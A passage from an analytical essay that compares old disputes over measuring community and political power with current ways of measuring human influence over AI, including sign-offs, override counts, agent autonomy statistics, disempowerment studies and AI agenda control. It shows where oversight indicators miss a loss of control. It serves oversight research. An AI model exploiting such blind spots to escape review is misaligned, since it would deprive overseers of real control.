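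The distinction matters because richer people may come to want something different. People who got what they wanted only because richer people wanted it too would then have no protection. A win rate would not show this weakness until the disagreements had begun.

Gilens also responded to Bashir's simulations, in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, but the regression wrongly estimated it to be near zero in more than 20 percent of cases. Gilens reran the code and found that Bashir had discarded about 95 percent of the simulated datasets, keeping only those that resembled the real data in certain ways, and that another step had shrunk the coefficients. Without these two steps, the regression produced a near-zero estimate less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens also pointed out that high correlation between two predictors makes estimates less precise but does not bias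 them.

This is a good answer to the simulation, but it assumes that Gilens and Page correctly adjusted for survey errors. When income groups answer the same oddly worded question, the wording can make their views look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated this effect and lowered the correlation between the two groups from 0.94 to 0.78. If the calculation above used 0.94 and kept the other two correlations unchanged, the coefficient for average citizens would be about −0.3. That would mean the government tended to do the opposite of what they wanted, which nobody in the dispute believes. Some adjustment is clearly necessary, but the result depends heavily on its size.

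### A paradox in the disagreements

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens and Page's adjustment was almost certainly too large and that the true amount of shared error is impossible to know. But Enns mainly criticizes Gilens's earlier work, in which Gilens tried to avoid the problem of high correlation by keeping only policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 10th and 90th income percentiles, this left 723 policies. On these policies, support among the affluent predicted adoption (0.46), while support among the poor did not (0.02).

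Enns shows that selecting policies this way can create such a result. The 723 policies include some that the affluent liked better and some that the poor liked better. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But the policies that the affluent liked better passed more often overall and, because of how the sets were defined, tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the sets put many successful policies at the low end of the poor's support and many failures at the high end, which weakened the overall relationship between support and adoption. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group can disappear when the groups are combined. When Enns allowed the two sets to have different average adoption rates, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

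Enns then simulated a government that gave the poor and the affluent equal weight. Applied to this simulation, Gilens's procedure produced estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had reported. The method could therefore have produced his finding whether or not it was true, the same criticism the pluralists had made of Hunter's method.

The corrected figures do not establish equal influence, though. In simulations where only the affluent mattered, Enns's corrected procedure still made the government look responsive to the poor. Enns concludes that the income groups' wishes are too highly correlated to tell from these data whom the government follows. Enns also finds that overall public opinion predicts policy at least as well as business groups' positions do. This is evidence that the public is not completely powerless, but it cannot show which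 part of the public has influence.

In the exchange *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asks Enns how much this changes politically, and suggests that most people took claims about rule by the rich as relative. Enns replies that much of the press coverage took the claim of zero influence literally, and that voters who believe it have little reason to take part in politics.

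They also discuss a pattern that neither side can fully explain. Among policies with the same level of support from the affluent, those that the poor liked less had about twice the odds of adoption. If the government followed only the affluent, the poor's opinion should make no difference, and if it followed both, the policies the poor liked less should be adopted less often. Something else must affect adoption, perhaps business lobbying or the wishes of people much richer than those at the 90th percentile. For example, a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare spending had the support of 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor. Most of the affluent opposed it, so adopting such a policy would hardly be a victory for them.

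The dispute also repeats the town researchers' difficulty in deciding whom to count as the elite. M. Kent Jennings had a similar problem with business leaders in Atlanta. In the national dispute, Enns points out that two schoolteachers can earn as much as a household at the 90th percentile, which was about $146,000 in 2012. Gilens and Page acknowledge this but argue that the affluent are a usable stand-in for the elite. In one survey, the views of the top 2 percent correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Only 76 respondents were in the top 2 percent, so the comparison is rough.

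The national data cover suppressed issues somewhat better than most town records do. Gilens included proposals that Congress never seriously discussed, as long as a pollster had asked about them. Gilens and Page say that their results therefore reflect some control over the agenda, although they cannot distinguish proposals that officials rejected from those that officials refused to consider. The data still omit demands that no pollster asked about.

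### Is democracy declining?

Both sides in the dispute over American policy used the same polls and outcomes. The dispute over democratic decline is more like the one between Hunter and Dahl, because the two sides rely on different kinds of evidence.

Many of the best-known measures of democracy depend on expert judgment. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks several specialists on each country about matters such as press freedom and the fairness of elections. It then uses a statistical model to combine their answers and adjust for some raters being harsher than others. By the early 2020s, expert ratings showed a clear global decline in democracy.

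In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used indicators that require less judgment, such as whether incumbents lose elections, how close the results are, and whether leaders respect term limits. These indicators showed little global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps from reading so much about democratic decline. They did not claim to have proved this, and they accepted that democracy might be declining in ways that only expert judgment can detect.

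One objection is that modern leaders use subtle methods that leave no countable trace, such as pressuring judges and buying up newspapers. Little and Meng answered that leaders do these things to stay in power, so if the methods work, incumbents should lose less often.

That is a reasonable test, but it can miss a real decline. For example, 40 of every 100 incumbents might lose fair elections in one decade. In the next, voters are angrier and 50 would lose fair elections, but ten of those stay in office by taking over the television stations. Forty incumbents lose in both decades, although elections have become less fair. Bachrach and Baratz's example of the president who never loses in Congress illustrates the same problem.

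Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied in the same journal. They argued that the countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means, that choosing and coding them also takes judgment, and that Little and Meng had not shown that experts were becoming more biased. The point about coverage is persuasive, because a country can hold close elections while its government jails critics. But the ratings could still be wrong about the parts of democracy that nobody can count.

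Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested for bias in a different set of ratings, from Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists about the state of American democracy. Using 19 of these surveys, they found that experts who had also rated countries for V-Dem, or who often posted on Twitter about threats to democracy, were no gloomier than the others. This counts against the idea that a vocal minority is responsible for the falling scores. It doesn't rule out a change of mood that affected all the experts equally, and the evidence is from one country. A more direct test would be to ask experts every few years to rate the same written description of an imaginary country. If the scores fell, the experts' standards must have changed.

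### How far the comparison goes

Expert ratings resemble the reputational method because both turn informed people's beliefs into numbers, and informants can agree and still be wrong. Counts of election losses resemble the decisional method because both record public events and miss what happens in private. As in the studies of Atlanta and New Haven, the method that relied on judgment gave the more troubling picture. This could mean that informants exaggerate, or that counting public events misses a good deal of power.

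The similarity has limits. Hunter's nominees voted on one another, while V-Dem's experts answer specific questions about institutions and do not usually rate themselves. The experts could also answer "no decline" much more easily than Hunter's judges could answer "no leaders". An election result gives less information than Dahl's cases, because it shows who lost but not who influenced the outcome.

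The critics in the two disputes also have to show different kinds of error. Hunter's critics could undermine his finding by showing that informants always exaggerate the power of prominent businessmen. A constant bias in experts' ratings would not create a false decline in democracy, because it would affect 2010 and 2020 equally. Little and Meng's explanation therefore works only if the experts' bias has grown over time, which is harder to show.

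The newer disputes have also been easier to check. Gilens made his data public, and his critics used them. Enns reproduced nearly every number, and Gilens could find the errors in Bashir's simulation because Bashir had posted the code. Among the town researchers, Dahl shared his interview transcripts, but Jennings would not name his influentials. Sharing made it clear which assumptions the answer depends on, such as the size of the adjustment for survey error, but it did not produce agreement, just as the 71 teams that analyzed the same immigration data did not agree. Further analysis of Gilens's data is unlikely to settle the question, because they include only 185 policies on which middle-income and affluent majorities disagreed.

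## What the pattern implies for measuring human influence over AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any machine seizing power. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems can do the work, institutions need people less, and people's votes and consumer choices may not be enough to keep institutions serving them. Losses in one area could cause losses in another, since economic power affects both politics and culture.

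People could lose influence over AI without anyone planning it, through steps that may each look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. If no single event marks the loss, people can notice it only through some indicator, and a poor indicator might miss the loss or show one that has not happened.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures. For the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common close relationships between people and AI become. For politics, they propose measuring whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge having no outside reference point for how well these systems serve people, and they leave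 open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that their argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, so an error in that estimate would affect the rest of the argument.

In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff lists "who benefits" as a fourth indicator of power, alongside the three used in the town studies. Most indicators of human influence over AI fit a similar scheme. Some record who signs a decision, others who changes the outcome, and others who seems to be in charge. A few try to measure who sets the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of neglecting.

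### Who signs

It is easiest to check whether a person approved a decision. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which lawyers read as requiring a person somewhere in the process. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who rubber-stamps the software's output provides no meaningful oversight. The newer AI Act is stricter. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), it requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The same paper warns that a regulator is no better placed than a client to verify this ability. Regulators may therefore fall back on counting signatures.

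The number of signatures can also stay the same while the review behind them weakens. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, and reports repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads too smoothly.

Similar indicators exist for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions such as running programs or sending messages. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent. This is safe and takes few resources, but like a list of a town's officeholders, the score shows what the arrangement allows, not what anyone does with it.

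Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions taken in actual use by agents that the company's customers had built, and found that 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Claude, Anthropic's own AI system, classified the actions. Checks by Anthropic's staff showed that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who was not there, so the true share is probably lower. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. If simple tasks grew faster than complex ones, the overall figure could rise while supervision of complex tasks declined.

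### Who changes the outcome

Counting overrides is closer to Dahl's counting of vetoes. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview by his employer, the research organization RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux says the trends he would watch include how often people override an AI system, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, its agent for writing software, show that two such indicators can move in opposite directions. New users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. By this measure, people give up control as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's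 starting and stopping.)

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, although Anthropic adds that these users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Not every interruption is a correction, either. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

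The choice of cut-off matters here, as it did for lists of town leaders. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Someone could use the same data to report either rapid growth in autonomy or hardly any change.

Research on courts and risk scores also shows that studies of human influence can measure different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and other studies in which people often overrode the advice. The laboratory study measured the software's effect on people, while the others measured people's effect on the result. The review also cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm,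 which implies that the value of an override depends on who makes it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, address this by comparing how much oversight is needed with how much takes place. The difference, which they call the oversight gap, can grow even when reviewers work as hard as before, because AI systems produce more code and experiments for them to check. Of the fourteen metrics they propose for AI research, those they consider easiest to start with include AI systems' permissions and how researchers spend their time. The hardest requires looking back to see how well oversight worked. Organizations that choose the easiest indicators will probably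 learn more about how they arranged their oversight than about whether it caught problems.

### Who is thought to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were handing their judgment to an AI assistant. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude used a four-level scale to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether the user left moral judgments to the assistant, and whether they handed over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. It also rated whether users treated the assistant as an authority.

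Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe ratings, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 percent of those about software. These ratings concern what could happen, because a transcript rarely reveals a user's real values. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent.

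The small percentages are sensitive to small errors. Over 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,140 severe ratings. Other errors would make the percentages too low. An initial filter removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe, and users who regretted following advice may not have come back to say so.

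Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Part of this increase could come from changes in who leaves ratings. As models improve, fewer people may complain about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample. But the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot be the whole explanation.

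Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average. This is a problem for any indicator based on asking people whether they feel in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, lists self-reports as a possible sign of disempowerment. These should work for people who regret what they did, but they will miss anyone who is content and mistaken. Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings.

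The study also measures something narrower than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even when the world around them does not reflect those values. Everyone in a country could meet this standard and still have no effect on its laws.

### Who sets the agenda

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion. They propose recording how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that ability.

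For example, any three members of a five-person committee can win a majority vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. If software takes one seat, four of the ten still consist only of people. If it takes two, only one does. Suppose instead that people keep all five seats, but software narrows forty proposals down to the two they vote on. All ten coalitions still consist only of people, but none can adopt the other 38 proposals. A researcher would have to ask about those proposals to notice the change.

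Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control and treat it as a separate way of losing influence. Boudreaux told RAND that people would not even know about the options the AI had excluded. AI agenda control resembles the nondecision but may be easier to study, because software that sorts proposals can keep a record of every one it rejects, while a town's unspoken customs leave no record of the demands they suppress. If the software writes the proposals itself, there may be no such record.

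Complaints are a poor measure of human influence over AI. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences, so a small number of appeals does not show that they are satisfied.

### An invented agency

Suppose a city agency receives 10,000 complaints about unsafe housing in a year. Software closes 9,000 of them and passes 1,000 to the staff, each with a recommendation. The staff sign all 1,000 and overturn 20 of the recommendations. Measured human control is 100 percent if the agency counts signatures, 2 percent if it counts overturned recommendations, and 10 percent if it counts the cases the staff see out of all 10,000 complaints.

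The signatures show that someone is answerable for each of the 1,000 decisions, but they may not show that anyone read the file. The signature rate also depends on the denominator. It is 100 percent for those decisions but only 10 percent for all 10,000 complaints, because nobody signed the other 9,000.

The staff overturned 2 percent of the 1,000 recommendations, so they are able to overrule them, but we can't tell from this rate whether they accepted the other 980 because they agreed or because they were in a hurry.

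The 10 percent figure shows how much the staff depend on the screening, but not how much influence people have lost to it. Before the agency bought the software, a clerk may have closed just as many complaints. If the city council wrote the screening rule and the software applies it faithfully, people decided those 9,000 cases in advance.

The staff agree with the software 98 percent of the time. When the agency has them decide a random sample of similar cases without seeing the advice, their decisions match it only 70 percent of the time. Without the advice, they would therefore have disagreed with the software in about 300 of the 1,000 cases instead of 20, so the advice changed at least 280 decisions. By Dahl's measure of power, the software's power over the staff is 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28.

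This is the most informative of the figures, but it too needs a comparison. If two employees working separately agree only 70 percent of the time, the software disagrees with either of them no more than a colleague would. The figure also doesn't show whether the advice made the decisions better or worse. The table gives two versions of the agency, both consistent with everything above.

| Invented agency, 1,000 cases | Software usually right | Software often wrong |
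|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overturn | 20 (67%) | 20 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions with the software | 10 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions if staff had worked alone | 270 | 100 |

(The table assumes that each case has a right and a wrong answer, that all 20 overrides were correct, and that staff working alone would have caught every wrong recommendation.)

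In the first version, the staff overturn few recommendations because few need overturning, and tenants are much better off with the software. In the second, the staff have stopped using judgment that would have prevented 80 more errors than it caused. To tell which version it is in, the agency has to find out which decisions were right, perhaps by inspecting some of the buildings, because it can't tell from the signatures, the overrides, the cases seen or the test without advice.

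### False alarms and missed losses

Boudreaux stresses trends over single figures, which helps with problems like that of the clerk who used to do the screening. But a trend in overrides can also mislead, because the number of overrides depends on both how often the software is wrong and how often people notice.

| Invented year | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share that staff catch | Overrides |
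|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Second, with better software | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Third, with worse software and less careful staff | 80 | 20% | 16 |

Between the first and second years, overrides fall by four-fifths although the staff are just as careful. Anyone who measures human control by overrides will wrongly report a serious loss. Between the second and third years, the staff's attention collapses, but the indicator doesn't change.

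Something like the second year may have happened at Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, its employees went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The better results suggest that employees intervened less because they had less to correct, though they could also have become less vigilant.

Measures of adoption are even more prone to false alarms. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government, and Anthropic later reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who spends 20 hours a week directing an agent may be building things they couldn't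 build before.

Handing over a task is also different from losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. Its concern is limited to the permanent loss of that ability.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns part of this distinction into a formula. Its index is the value a person could originally have achieved alone minus the value expected with an AI adviser, judged by the person's original goals. Someone who could have reached 60 alone and reaches 80 with advice scores −20, where a negative score means the advice helped. If this person's skills then decline until they could reach only 40 alone, the score stays at −20 as long as the advice remains equally good. The paper therefore also models what people can secure without relying on the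 adviser's messages. Under its assumptions, this shrinks as the adviser's influence grows. An agency should likewise want to know both how well its decisions turn out and how well its staff could manage without the software.

A government that treated every fall in approvals as a loss of control might respond to false alarms by requiring people to approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding the rule, but its argument fits the evidence that tired reviewers approve almost anything.

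### How far the town studies apply

Applying the town researchers' experience to AI is an inference, because they were not studying machines. As in the town studies, every indicator requires choices about what to count, and reasonable choices can put human control of the same office at 2 percent or 100 percent. The reviews found only a moderate association between method and finding, so they do not show that the choice of indicator will determine the answer for AI.

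The direction of the bias probably does not carry over to AI. In the town studies and the dispute over democratic decline, the methods that relied on people's judgment produced the more troubling findings. With AI, users' opinions may be the reassuring measure, because people often like the conversations in which they rely least on their own judgment. Signatures are also reassuring, while a count of overrides can look alarming even in an office that works well. Researchers therefore can't choose a cautious indicator for AI based on which method found elites in the 1960s.

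A more basic difference is that Hunter and Dahl compared groups of people. If bankers lost influence in Atlanta, the mayor or the neighborhoods presumably gained it. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, worry about people as a whole. Domhoff distinguishes distributive power, or who has power over whom, from collective power, a group's capacity to achieve its common goals. The town studies measured distributive power. AI could make a society far more productive, which Domhoff would count towards its collective power, and still leave its people less able to change course.

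A measure of whether people still make the decisions can give the wrong answer about how evenly influence is shared among them, and vice versa. If five executives used AI to run most of an economy, people would still make all the final decisions, but nearly everyone would have lost influence. Chan and colleagues raise a version of this concern about AI companies, where automation could leave fewer people in control of AI development. Conversely, citizens could have equal influence over a government that no longer responds to any of them, and a measure of concentration would not detect the problem. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. Because that description could also fit three generals, they also record who the members are.

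It is also harder to say who gained the influence that people lost. Hunter's businessmen had particular goals for Atlanta, but a screening rule may have no goals of its own. When the agency's staff follow its software, they may in effect be following the council that wrote the rule, the manager who bought the product, or the company that trained it. A researcher could take an approach similar to Dahl's or Domhoff's and trace who chose the software and who can change it.

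AI's influence is in some ways easier to study than power in Atlanta was. Hunter couldn't rerun a year of the city's politics without the chairman of Coca-Cola to see what changed, but an agency can withhold its AI software's advice from a random half of its cases and compare the results. Software also usually keeps better records than city leaders keep of their informal meetings. These advantages apply mainly to studies of single offices. Researchers have no second economy without AI to use as a comparison, and combining results from thousands of offices would not show who decides what the offices are for.

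### Safeguards

The most obvious precaution is to use several indicators. Domhoff recommends very different types, so that their flaws tend to cancel out. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers also find more defects in AI-generated work, which would be more worrying than either change alone. But several indicators can all miss the same thing, as the standard methods missed the women in Stonier's suburb. Signatures, overrides and the test without advice all come from the agency's 1,000 cases, so none of them covers the 9,000 complaints that the software closed.

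The agency could cover the closed complaints by having staff read a random sample. If they read 300 and would have pursued 15, the software is probably closing about 450 complaints a year that staff would have pursued, with a likely range of roughly 230 to 670. Even the low end is more than ten times the number of recommendations that staff overturn.

For the cases that staff do see, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people record their own judgment before they see the software's. In his own work, Boudreaux also writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything. The book further recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and requiring reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen and reports that a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate. *Man and machine* cites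 the same authors for the finding that advice did improve accuracy, though people still did worse than the algorithm. An agency should therefore test its own staff before it assumes that advice helps or harms them.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers cases they should flag and seeing whether they do. This measures attention directly, and unlike a count of overrides, it doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong. A reader of the post points out that such tests mostly cover the failures people expect. They also miss institutional failures, as when an employee flags a problem and a manager who fears liability does nothing.

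The agency should decide in advance which results would count as a loss, but it would currently find little guidance. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) examined 32 documents on AI governance and found that all invoke human oversight or a similar principle, but none defines a quantity an auditor could calculate to check it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. This would help only if participation meant more than being present, because staff at the hypothetical agency could sign every case it reviews and still catch only 10 percent of the errors.

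A better threshold might require staff to catch at least 70 percent of planted errors. How well it works depends on how many errors are planted. With 50, staff who normally catch 80 percent would fail by chance about 3 percent of the time, and staff who normally catch half would almost never pass. With ten, the first group would fail 12 percent of the time and the second would pass 17 percent of the time. The agency can calculate these risks before it sees any results and choose how many errors to plant with the resources it has.

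Fixing the threshold early also answers an objection like the one Merelman made to the critics of pluralism. Without a fixed threshold, someone who expects disempowerment can interpret falling overrides as surrender and rising overrides as resistance, while someone who expects none can interpret the fall as trust and the rise as healthy supervision. Both should have to say beforehand what result would change their minds. But the threshold should not be a quota for overrides, because staff could meet it by reversing trivial recommendations.

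Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work. The agency could test this by switching the software off for a week each year. A bad week would not prove that people had lost control, since hospitals depend on electricity without being controlled by it. The result matters more for software that makes judgments, because the city may someday want those judgments made differently.
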